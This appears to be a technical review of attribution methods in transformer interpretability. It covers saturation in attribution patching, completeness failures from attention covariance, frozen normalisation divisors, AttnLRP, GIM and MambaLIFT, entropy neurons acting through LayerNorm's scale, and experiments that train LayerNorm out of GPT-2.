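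An attention weight is saturated when it is so close to its maximum that raising the attention score, or lowering it slightly, has almost no effect. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, its weight follows a sigmoid curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A straight line drawn from either flat end misses the steep part. If a swap lowers the attention score from 8 to −8, the output falls by 0.999, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.005. Starting from the steep part, attribution patching can overestimate the change instead. Raising the score from 0 to 8 increases the output by 0.5, but the slope at 0 predicts an increase of 2.

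Kramár and colleagues found two classes of failure in attribution patching, one of which was saturation. They compared the method's ranking with the true effects in Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks for the country of Barcelona. Attribution patching ranked many queries and keys with large effects far too low, and for many of these, the swap changed the attention weights a lot.

Their remedy is to calculate the softmax exactly and approximate only what comes after it. For a query, the program combines the new query with the old keys to get the new attention weights, then estimates

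change in f ≈ Σₖ (new sₖ − old sₖ) · gₖ

with a similar formula for keys. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In the example with two positions, the estimate is exact because the output is linear in the weights. On the Barcelona prompt, it removed most of the false negatives.

The remedy doesn't help with redundancy. If a swap lowers A's attention score from 10 to −10 in the three-position example, B takes over the weight and the formula gives almost exactly zero. That is the true effect of the single swap, which is what Kramár and colleagues set out to estimate. The higher temperature, however, affects both cases. With attention scores of 8 and 0, it raises the derivative from 0.0003 to 0.018. Some of its benefit on real tasks may therefore come from saturated heads rather than redundant ones. The experiments by Edin and colleagues do not separate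 the two.

### The covariance that breaks completeness

Gradient times input has a further problem in an attention head, because its scores don't add up to the output. Ali and colleagues describe the discrepancy in their Proposition 3.1. As before, R stands for a gradient-times-input score, here summed over the entries of a token's vector. Let xᵢ be the vectors that enter the head and yₜ the vectors that leave it. If the xᵢ supply the queries as well as the keys and values, the proposition becomes

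Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = Σₜ R(yₜ) + 2 · Σₜ Covₜ(z, g)

Covₜ(z, g) is the covariance between attention scores and sensitivities across the positions that token t attends to, with each position weighted by its attention weight. It is positive if the head gives higher scores to the positions that help the output more.

Each term comes from a different route through the head. The values enter linearly, so gradient times input passes their total on correctly, which gives the first term. The keys enter through the attention scores, and summing each score times its derivative gives Σⱼ zⱼsⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ), which is the covariance. The queries add the same amount, because an attention score is a product of a query and a key, and gradient times input counts a product of two factors twice.

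Ali and colleagues derive the equation under the assumption that the attention scores and the token vectors each average to zero under every set of weights. The assumption turns out to be unnecessary. Their appendix gives a general version with two longer terms, and a line of algebra shows that each of them equals the covariance. (The queries and keys do have to be linear in the token vectors, without added constants.)

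For example, if the attention scores are 1 and 0 and the values are 1 and 0, the weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 0.731. The covariance between scores and values is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, so the attributions sum to 0.731 + 2 × 0.197 = 1.12, about 54% more than the output. Gradient times input loses nearly the whole total at a normalisation layer, but in an attention head the total can be too large or too small, depending on the sign of the covariance.

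As a test for vanishing gradients, checking whether the attribution scores sum to the output is least useful where the gradients vanish. With attention scores of 8 and 0, the attributions sum to 1.005 for an output of 0.9997, and in the three-position example the sum is even closer to the output. The sums are nearly right because the values receive all the credit and the queries and keys almost none, even though the output in both examples depends entirely on where the head attends.

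Ali and colleagues restore completeness by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. This removes the covariance, but the queries and keys then receive no credit for any output.

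## Backward rules that hold the scale factor fixed

Ali and colleagues freeze both the LayerNorm divisors and the attention weights in the backward pass. This takes one "detach" call at each place where the code computes them, and the program then calculates gradient times input as usual. The method is at least as fast as the ordinary calculation because it computes fewer derivatives.

In the running example, holding the divisor fixed gives x₁ a score of 0.6 and x₂ a score of 0. These scores add up to the output, but the score for x₂ leaves out its effect on the divisor.

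When a backward rule holds LayerNorm's standard deviation fixed, the mean still varies with the input. For the vector (1, 2, 6), the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2.16, so the third output is (6 − 3)/2.16 = 1.39. Each entry has a weight of one third in the mean, so the scores for this output are −0.15, −0.31 and +1.85. The first two entries score below zero because raising either one would raise the mean, which is subtracted from the third. RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean, so the first two entries would score exactly zero under the same rule.

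Freezing the attention weights and normalisation divisors makes attention and normalisation linear. If the MLPs use ReLU and no layer adds a constant, the whole frozen network is homogeneous of degree 1, so by Euler's theorem its gradient-times-input scores sum to the output.

Ali and colleagues tested two trained transformers, one that classifies film reviews from the SST-2 dataset and one that recognises handwritten digits. For each example, they compared the output with the sum of the scores over all input entries. With both freezes, the two numbers were close. The researchers suspect that the remaining gaps come from constants that the linear layers add, because a constant can't be attributed to any input. With plain gradient times input, the sums for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

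The gaps can be much larger in other models. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) measured them in two sizes of VMamba, an image classifier that uses Mamba-style recurrent units instead of attention. MambaLRP, which also freezes the divisors, missed the output by a median of 31% in the smaller model and 19% in the larger one. For gradient times input, the figures were 82% and 86%. VMamba adds constants in its LayerNorms, convolutions and MLPs, and these absorb part of the relevance.

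### Putting the words back

A correct total doesn't guarantee a useful ranking, so Ali and colleagues also tested the order of the scores. They replaced every word of a text with a marker for unknown words, then restored the original words from the highest score to the lowest, recording the probability of the correct class after each step. The area under the curve of these probabilities is high if the top-scoring words together are enough to restore the prediction.

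| Dataset | Random order | Gradient times input | Attention weights frozen | Divisors frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |

Freezing the divisors accounts for most of the improvement on these four datasets and on the other five tested. Freezing only the attention weights helps less, and on IMDB it makes the result slightly worse.

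The model ran with live divisors throughout this test, so the frozen scores ranked words well even for an intervention that changes the scale. But the test uses only how the scores rank the words, so it can't show whether a word with a score of 0.6 contributes twice as much as a word with 0.3, or whether a score of exactly zero is right.

Jafari and colleagues compared the sizes of effects as well as their order. Their method, RelP, uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance-propagation rules. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's correlation with the measured effects was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Each measured effect comes from actually swapping activations, so this is stronger evidence than a ranking. However, RelP changes the rules for several kinds of layer at once, so freezing the divisor may not explain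 all of the improvement.

### Half the credit to each factor

Attribution that freezes the attention weights ignores how the model computed them. Achtibat and colleagues objected to this and in 2024 proposed AttnLRP, which also passes credit back through the weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out AttnLRP's rules. When two quantities multiply, each receives half of the credit. This applies where attention weights multiply values and again where queries multiply keys.

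Halving the gradient corrects the double counting of products. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, whose product is 180. Gradient times input gives the input a score of 360. Halving the gradient reduces the score to 180, which is how much the product falls when the input is set to zero.

Halving the score is too strong a correction for a component that affects only the query or only the key. If the 3 contributed to the query but the key were 15 regardless, removing the 3 would still lower the product by 180, but the halved score would be 90. Edin and colleagues concede that dividing by two is too coarse for components that contribute more to one of the two than to the other.

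With three factors, the result depends on the order of multiplication. You and colleagues use the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets 12 and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. The table adds the remaining order, in which 2 and 4 are multiplied first.

| Order of multiplication | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
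| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| (2 × 4) × 3 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All three programs compute the same function, so the rule breaks implementation invariance. The average is the Shapley value. Kakati and Puhan prove that this holds for any start and end values if each step splits the joint effect equally, as DeepLIFT does.

This problem is worst with a zero baseline. Every order divides the joint effect of any two factors equally between them, so the order changes only how the joint effect of all three is divided. The last factor gets half of it and the others get a quarter each. With a zero baseline, the whole output is a joint effect of all three factors. In the earlier example of the firm's spending, that effect is only 5.5 of the 86, so the order matters less. Depending on the order, the amount scores 8.1 or 9.5, the price 61.9 or 63.3, and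 the exchange rate 14.6 or 16.

You et al. looked for the effect in a small trained digit classifier with linear attention, a variant without the softmax, in which a program can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first. Two versions with the same weights gave identical predictions, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither version's scores agreed with leave-one-out, with correlations of 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave both versions the same scores, as implementation invariance requires, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance did not make the scores match the effects of removing parts of the input.

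In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so a program can't reorder them in this way. VMamba does contain a product of three factors, but Kakati and Puhan found that the order hardly mattered. The maps from the three orders had rank correlations of 0.995 to 0.997 with the map from an equal three-way split. They measured the change from reference images of random noise rather than from zero activations, which may partly explain the small differences.

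### Through the softmax or around it

After the first halving, AttnLRP has to pass the attention weights' half of the credit back through the softmax. Let R(sⱼ) be the credit of the weight sⱼ. The attention score zⱼ then receives

R(zⱼ) = zⱼ · ( R(sⱼ) − sⱼ · Σₖ R(sₖ) )

This is the gradient-times-input rule for a softmax, so it has the same weakness. The head with attention scores of 1 and 0 and values of 1 and 0 has an output of 0.731. Halving this output gives 0.366 to the values and 0.366 to the attention weights, but only 0.098 of the attention weights' share reaches the attention scores, so the total is 0.464 instead of 0.731. You et al. describe the rules as conserving relevance, which is true at the multiplications but not at this softmax.

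In general, a head whose own output is the quantity to explain keeps a total of

½ · ( output + covariance of attention scores and values )

For attention scores of 8 and 0, the covariance is nearly zero, so almost exactly half of the credit disappears. The same happens when two positions carry the same information and attention self-repair cancels the gradient.

You and colleagues tested whether this step improves the scores. The version without it is the frozen-attention rule of Ali and colleagues, which You and colleagues call CP-LRP. Using BERT models trained to classify film reviews, they masked one token at a time and calculated the correlation between the resulting changes in the model's output and each method's scores. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly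 in the first case and slowly in the second, so a larger gap between the two curves is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention weights frozen (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
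| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, freezing the attention weights more than doubles the correlation with leave-one-out. On IMDB, whose reviews are longer, it changes the correlation by only 0.01. You et al. write that AttnLRP is ahead on the cumulative tests, but in their results this is true only for SST.

Leave-one-out (last row) correlates perfectly with itself by definition, but on IMDB its removal gap is less than half that of either relevance method. A method that matched leave-one-out exactly would therefore do poorly on the cumulative test. Long reviews often express the same opinion several times, so removing one word may change little while removing many changes a lot. (For the cumulative test on IMDB, You and colleagues also removed blocks of 16 tokens rather than single ones.) A good result on one test is thus little evidence of how a method will do on the other.

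You and colleagues then skipped the softmax in only some of BERT's twelve layers. On SST, skipping it in the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than skipping it everywhere, while skipping it in only the first six gave 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers. The IMDB results don't fit this pattern well, since skipping the softmax in the last two layers reduced the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

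They say the softmax causes the difference between the two methods. But CP-LRP also drops the halving where attention weights multiply values, so the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

### Credit for suppressing a name

AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on GPT-2 Small. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) replaced the input vectors of 300 sentences with zeros, in order of attributed relevance and in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves for the probability of the predicted word. A larger gap is better. It was 0.066 for AttnLRP, 0.049 for CP-LRP, 0.085 for the paper's own method, UNPACK, and −0.001 for a random order.

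UNPACK starts from each component's direct contribution to the output and traces it back to the words. At each attention head, it splits the credit equally among the queries, keys and values. It handles LayerNorm with "marginal normalisation", which centres each component's output and divides it by the standard deviation of the whole residual stream. Chen and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant, so this is another frozen scale, and a component receives no credit for its effect on the divisor.

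Chen and colleagues' most informative comparison concerns the name task, where the second "John" in the prompt helps the model avoid answering "John". On its own, a name in the prompt tends to raise the probability of that same name. They measured how much of the credit for this copying remains when the name is a repetition.

| Method | Credit of a new name for predicting itself | Credit of the repeated name for predicting itself | Credit of a new name for predicting another name |
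|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 73.9% | 26.2% | 2.5% |
| AttnLRP | 54.5% | 2.1% | −4.3% |
| UNPACK | 23.9% | 7.3% | 8.7% |

The percentages are shares of the total positive credit in the prompt. Under AttnLRP and UNPACK, the repeated name loses nearly all its advantage over an unrelated name, but under CP-LRP it keeps about a third. This is consistent with how the circuit works, because the heads that suppress the repeated name do so largely by changing the queries of later heads that copy names. CP-LRP freezes the attention weights, so credit can't pass through those queries. Chen and colleagues point out that no correct answer exists for these numbers, so the comparison can't show that one method is right.

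A constant offset in the output scores affects every method that conserves relevance. In the same paper, GPT-2's raw output scores are around −100, and adding a constant to all of them would not change the model's predictions. If AttnLRP starts from the raw score, its attributions mostly explain this arbitrary offset, and its ranking passes the removal test on only 6% of sentences. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average over the vocabulary first, which raises the pass rate to 99%.

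### GIM on a circuit benchmark

Edin and colleagues tested GIM, which combines frozen divisors, halving and the softer softmax, on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In this benchmark, a method must find a circuit, a small set of connections between components that is responsible for a behaviour. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the models range from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B.

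Each method first scores all the connections. The benchmark then keeps the fraction k with the highest scores and replaces the activations on all the others with those from a contrasting prompt. If m is the margin between the output scores of the correct and the wrong answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

F(k) = ( m(circuit) − m(empty circuit) ) / ( m(full model) − m(empty circuit) )

A value of 1 means the circuit has the same margin as the full model. The CPR metric is the area under F(k) from k = 0 to k = 1. The CMD metric is the area between F(k) and 1, with the connections ranked by the absolute value of their scores.

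| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| The same with integrated gradients, best variant | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

Edge attribution patching applies attribution patching to connections. GIM performs far better than it on CPR, but the three methods perform almost equally on CMD.

A CPR above 1 means that the circuits give the correct answer with a larger margin than the model does, because they leave out connections that work against the answer. A method therefore scores better on CPR if it gets the sign of each connection right, since the benchmark keeps the helpful connections and overwrites the harmful ones. CMD rewards circuits that reproduce the model's margin. Edin and colleagues object to CMD because it penalises a method for finding strong harmful connections, which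 enter the circuit early and reduce the margin. This is a fair objection to the ranking by absolute value, but a circuit that outperforms the model is of little use to someone who wants to know how the model behaves rather than how to improve its answers.

The benchmark also includes real patching, which swaps one connection at a time and measures the effect. On the name task, real patching scored slightly higher than GIM with GPT-2 (2.30 versus 2.24) but lower with a small Qwen model (1.21 versus 2.02). Exact measurements of single connections don't always produce the best circuit, because the benchmark replaces many connections together.

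### Unfreezing LayerNorm

These results don't show how much the frozen divisor contributes to GIM. The ablations that tested the softmax correction also cover the divisor. They score the words of a prompt instead of connections, which takes much less computation. They use two metrics. Comprehensiveness is the average relative fall in the output as words are replaced with blank spaces, starting with the highest-scoring. A method does well on it by finding words whose joint removal destroys the prediction. Sufficiency is the same average when the replacement starts with the lowest-scoring words, so lower is better, and a method does well by finding words that the model doesn't need.

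On BoolQ, letting the divisors change again had these effects:

| Model | Comprehensiveness, frozen | Comprehensiveness, live | Sufficiency, frozen | Sufficiency, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

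Qwen-2.5 3B is an exception, and not only on BoolQ. Live divisors raised this model's comprehensiveness on five of six datasets and left it unchanged on the sixth. On hate-speech detection, comprehensiveness rose from 0.63 to 0.81. Sufficiency got worse on five of the six, so for this model the choice depends on whether the user wants to find the words that matter or the words that don't. Edin and colleagues do not explain why this model differs from the others.

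Freezing the divisors without the other two modifications is much less reliable. On BoolQ, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.50 for Llama-3.2 1B but lowered it from 0.57 to 0.43 for Qwen-2.5 3B. On hate-speech detection, it lowered comprehensiveness for the same Qwen model from 0.53 to 0.18. In Ali and colleagues' results, by contrast, freezing the divisors alone helped on every dataset.

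One possible reason is that two errors partly offset each other. A live divisor removes credit at every normalisation layer, while gated MLPs and query-key products count credit twice. If a user freezes the divisors but doesn't halve the credit passing through the products, the double counting remains and can build up from layer to layer. The ablations fit this explanation. Removing only the halving from GIM lowered comprehensiveness on BoolQ in all five models, and in Gemma-2 2B it fell from 0.59 to 0.09. Edin and colleagues report that the modifications work much better together than separately, but have no theory of why.

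### Letting credit through the scale

MambaLIFT instead gives the inputs credit for their effect on the divisor. It compares the activations for an image with those for a reference image. At a LayerNorm, it treats the output as the product of the content and the factor 1/σ, and splits the joint effect of their changes equally between them. It then passes the factor's share back to the entries of the vector according to how much each entry's square changed.

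In the running example, the baseline is (4, 3) and the input is (3, 4). The factor 1/r is 0.2 at both points, so the rule gives x₁ a score of −0.2 through the content for its change of −1. The squares of x₁ and x₂ change by −7 and +7. Near a squared length of 25, each additional unit of squared length lowers the factor by 0.004. The factor multiplies an average x₁ of 3.5, so each unit lowers the output by 0.014. This adds 0.098 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 0.098 from that of x₂. The final scores are −0.102 for x₁ and −0.098 for x₂, very close to the Shapley value of −0.1 each. The frozen scale gives −0.2 and 0.

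The same rule fails badly from the baseline (0, 0). With e = 0.00001, the factor at the baseline is 316, and averaging it with 0.2 produces scores of about +304 and −303 for an output of 0.6. Integrated gradients gave +3.31 and −2.71, and its scores grow with the logarithm of 1/e. This rule's scores grow with the square root of 1/e, so dividing e by 100 makes them ten times larger. Like integrated gradients, this rule needs a reference whose activations are not much shorter than the real ones.

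Kakati and Puhan use four images of random noise as references and average the results. They tested the method on 1,000 images by replacing pixels with the mean colour in both orders and measuring the gap between the two curves.

| Method | Divisors | Smaller VMamba | Larger VMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | live | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| LRP with a frozen LayerNorm | frozen | 0.94 | 0.88 |
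| Integrated gradients from noise images | live | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | frozen | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | live | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLIFT has the best results, but its lead over MambaLRP is small. When Kakati and Puhan replaced the pixels with a blurred version of the image instead, the lead nearly vanished. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference were 0.003 to 0.118 in the smaller model and −0.029 to 0.087 in the larger one.

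The comparison also doesn't isolate the treatment of the divisor, because MambaLIFT differs from MambaLRP in its use of a reference and in how it assigns credit to gates. Both methods benefit far more from a special rule for convolutions, which favours contributions with the same sign as the unit's output or its change. On the images used for tuning, this rule raised the result from 2.79 to 4.10 for MambaLIFT and from 1.89 to 3.85 for MambaLRP. On this evidence, freezing the divisor does little harm if the rest of the method is good.

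MambaLIFT's scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the reference, almost to the limit of numerical precision, but this is a weak guarantee. Kakati and Puhan planted four errors in their program, and with one, a wrong derivative, the scores still added up correctly. They caught it only by checking that the scores approach the ordinary gradient when the image and the reference are almost the same. The maps also depend heavily on the choice of reference. Maps made with a black reference and a mean-colour reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11, although the scores in both added up correctly.

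Kakati and Puhan also compared the attribution scores with the effects of interventions in which they reset one part of a block to its value for the reference image. The rank correlation between score and effect was 0.24 for a whole recurrent branch and −0.09 for the gates that select information. The method attributed 30% of the difference between the outputs to the model's memory of earlier image positions. But when they removed that memory in all blocks, the score of the predicted class rose by 29% of that difference.

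## Components that act only by changing the scale

In the running example at (3, 4), freezing the divisor gives x₂ a score of 0, which is its direct effect on the output. Removing x₂ and recomputing the divisor gives a score of −0.4, which is its total effect, including the change in the scale factor.

A short formula connects the two. Let ℓ be the output, D the direct effect of a component, and S and S′ the divisor before and after its removal. Removing the component leaves an output of ℓ − D if the divisor is fixed and (S/S′)(ℓ − D) if it is live. The total effect is therefore

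T = D − (S/S′ − 1) · (ℓ − D)

For x₂, whose removal lowers the divisor from 5 to 3, this gives 0 − (5/3 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.4. For x₁, the direct effect is the whole output, so nothing remains to rescale and both effects are 0.6.

The last bracket is the output of the other components. In a language model, a component that lengthens the final vector by 1% therefore shrinks every logit (the output score of a word) by about 1%, including the logits of words unrelated to the component.

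This effect is easiest to study in the last layer, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding (the matrix that turns the final vector into logits) come after it. Removing a component from an earlier layer also changes what later components do, so the total effect of removing it includes those changes.

### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

A neuron in the last MLP layer adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Some of these output vectors are unusually long, yet they hardly affect the logits when the scale is frozen. Training usually penalises large weights, so a long vector that did nothing should have shrunk. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explained how the neurons with these vectors, called "entropy neurons", work.

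In GPT-2 Small, the final vector has 768 entries, and the unembedding maps it to 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition sorts the 768 directions by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. The amplification drops sharply to almost zero at about the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so directions form an effective null space. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. This makes the final vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. The probabilities become more even (their entropy rises), but the most likely word usually stays the same.

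The running example shows why this might be useful. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the first word's logit exceeds the second's by 5f. Without x₂, f is 1 and the first word has a probability of 99.3%. With x₂ = 4, f is 0.6 and the probability is 95.3%. If the first word is correct, x₂ increases the loss (the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability) by 0.04. If the second word is correct, x₂ reduces the loss by 1.96. The lower confidence therefore reduces the average loss if the first word is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

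Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism on six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and 100 randomly chosen neurons, using mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average. They measured the absolute change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the LayerNorm divisor allowed to change and once with it fixed at its original value.

The total and direct effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons because, by the formula for T, a neuron with a short output vector barely changes the divisor.

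Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The divisor accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism does not depend on subtracting the mean. The cause of the variation is unclear. The researchers suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, encourages entropy neurons, because a Pythia model trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than one trained without it.

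GPT-2 Small becomes very confident when a passage repeats. On 200-token sequences made of the same 100 tokens twice, the researchers capped one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first half. The entropy of the predictions in the second half then fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence there.

Direct logit attribution, a widely used method, gives these neurons almost no credit because it measures only the direct effect D. It divides a component's output by the original, frozen divisor, then multiplies the result by the unembedding.

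### Directions that still affect the prediction

In some models, these directions matter more than the name "null space" suggests. The unembedding's amplification is an average over the whole vocabulary, but a prediction mostly depends on a few likely words. A direction that barely changes the average logit can still determine whether the model predicts "cup" or "glass".

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested this in seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. In the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, Xu replaced the final vector's content with its average over other texts, keeping the scale fixed. For comparison, Xu also made random changes of the same length.

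The changes in the weakest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. They changed the most likely word in 25–48% of texts, compared with 10–29% for the random changes. Shrinking all logits by the same factor could not change the most likely word, because it preserves the order of the logits. In 56 further combinations of model, text type and position, the effect on the probabilities was only 1.00 to 1.21 times as large when the scale could change as when it was held fixed.

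Xu's result is compatible with the experiment on entropy neurons. He replaced everything in a band of directions several times wider than the null space in GPT-2 Small, whereas an entropy neuron adds one particular vector. His result may also help explain the low figures for Pythia. If the weakest directions in Pythia still affect the choice between likely words, a neuron that writes into them has a sizeable direct effect as well as an effect on the divisor.

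Other work suggests that entropy neurons can do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studies cases in which a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons made the model switch from relying on one source, the prompt or its training, to the other more often than ablating 100 random sets of neurons did. A uniform rescaling can't reorder the logits, so some of these neurons probably have a direct effect too.

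*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that a base model and the chat model made from it have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. It therefore finds little support for the idea that these neurons explain the difference in confidence between the two models. Similar weights don't rule out a change in how strongly the neurons activate.

### Training LayerNorm out of the model

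A more drastic way to test what the divisor does is to remove it. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a constant, its average over many tokens. Changing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so they changed one at a time and continued training in between. This took 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL. On a filtered collection of texts, the loss of the resulting models was only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm.

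They then checked direct logit attribution in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the final LayerNorm and recorded the change in the correct word's logit. They call this change the head's "direct effect", meaning that the later layers don't react to the removal. In this report's terms, it is the total effect of a removal at the very end of the network, because the LayerNorm scale is recomputed after the removal.

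| Quantity | Final divisor | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, as used here, and direct logit attribution | frozen | do not react |
| "Direct effect" in Baroni and colleagues | live | do not react |
| Total effect of an ordinary ablation | live | react |

On 1,000 text sequences, direct logit attribution differed from the live-scale result by 49% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 30–66%. This is the average size of the error divided by the average size of the effect, so it counts both overestimates and underestimates. The error was 58% in a control model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. It was 0% in the model without LayerNorm, because the logits are then a linear function of the components' outputs.

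An error of 49% is possible even though single heads usually change the divisor very little, because the formula for T multiplies this small change by the whole remaining logit, not just the head's own contribution. If the logit is 10 and a head contributes 0.1 of that, a 1% change in the divisor changes the logit by about as much as the head's contribution does.

The figure therefore also depends on the arbitrary offset of the logits, which Rushing and Nanda remove by subtracting the average logit. Baroni and colleagues' formula does not include this step, so part of the 49% may come from the offset unless their program removes it.

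The models without LayerNorm provide a second test of entropy neurons. In the original GPT-2 Medium, mean-ablating each of the top three changed the loss. In the model without LayerNorm, the same neurons were still present, but ablating them had no effect. This confirms that they act through the divisor in GPT-2. Ablation also had a weaker effect in the control model than in the original, so the extra training accounts for some of the reduction.

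The model without LayerNorm was more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. The most extreme case was GPT-2 XL, whose average loss on an unfiltered collection of texts rose from 2.4 to 130, although its median loss hardly changed. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. Replacing LayerNorm's input-dependent divisor with a constant probably contributed, because it removes a limit on how large the logits can get.

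The earlier finding that attribution patching is no more accurate without LayerNorm comes from a test on 480 prompts from the name task. The researchers compared the method's estimates with the effects of real swaps of the residual stream before each block. They subtracted the error in the model without LayerNorm from the error in the control model, so a positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm improved accuracy. The average difference over layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). Other nonlinearities, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs, must therefore be enough to limit the method on this task. LayerNorm may still contribute error, since removing one source may not help much when others remain.

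Training can also change how a network works internally. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. Results from the modified models are therefore only indirect evidence about the originals.

Baroni and colleagues originally concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they claim only that GPT-2 models can perform comparably without it. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since they tested no other model family. A later method, *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026), removes the internal normalisation layers but by default keeps the final one, through which entropy neurons act, to stabilise the scale.

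### Self-repair without any repairing component

Rushing and Nanda also found that self-repair can occur without later components adjusting, because the final normalisation can itself compensate for the removal of an attention head.

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10 and a head has a direct effect of 0.5. With a fixed divisor, removing the head lowers the logit to 9.5. If the removal also makes the final vector 2% shorter, normalisation multiplies the 9.5 by about 1.02, which gives 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the change in scale offsets 38% of the loss.

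A 2% change doesn't require an unusual head. If v is the final vector and c is the head's output, the squared length after removal is

|v − c|² = |v|² − 2(v · c) + |c|²

If the head's output is perpendicular to everything else and a fifth as long as v, removing it leaves 96% of v's squared length, or 98% of its length. Removing the output shortens v more if it points in the same direction as the other components, which is likely when several of them raise the same word's logit.

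Rushing and Nanda measured how removing one head's output changed the divisor in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 100% of these tokens when they replaced the output with zeros, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output on unrelated text. They looked for a head with a clear effect, so these percentages aren't typical of all heads.

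Another head in the same model provides a cleaner test because it is in the last layer. Attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer of this model, so only the final LayerNorm can respond to a change in the head's output. Setting that output to zero sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive. An analyst who relied on this ablation would conclude that the head lowered the correct word's logit.

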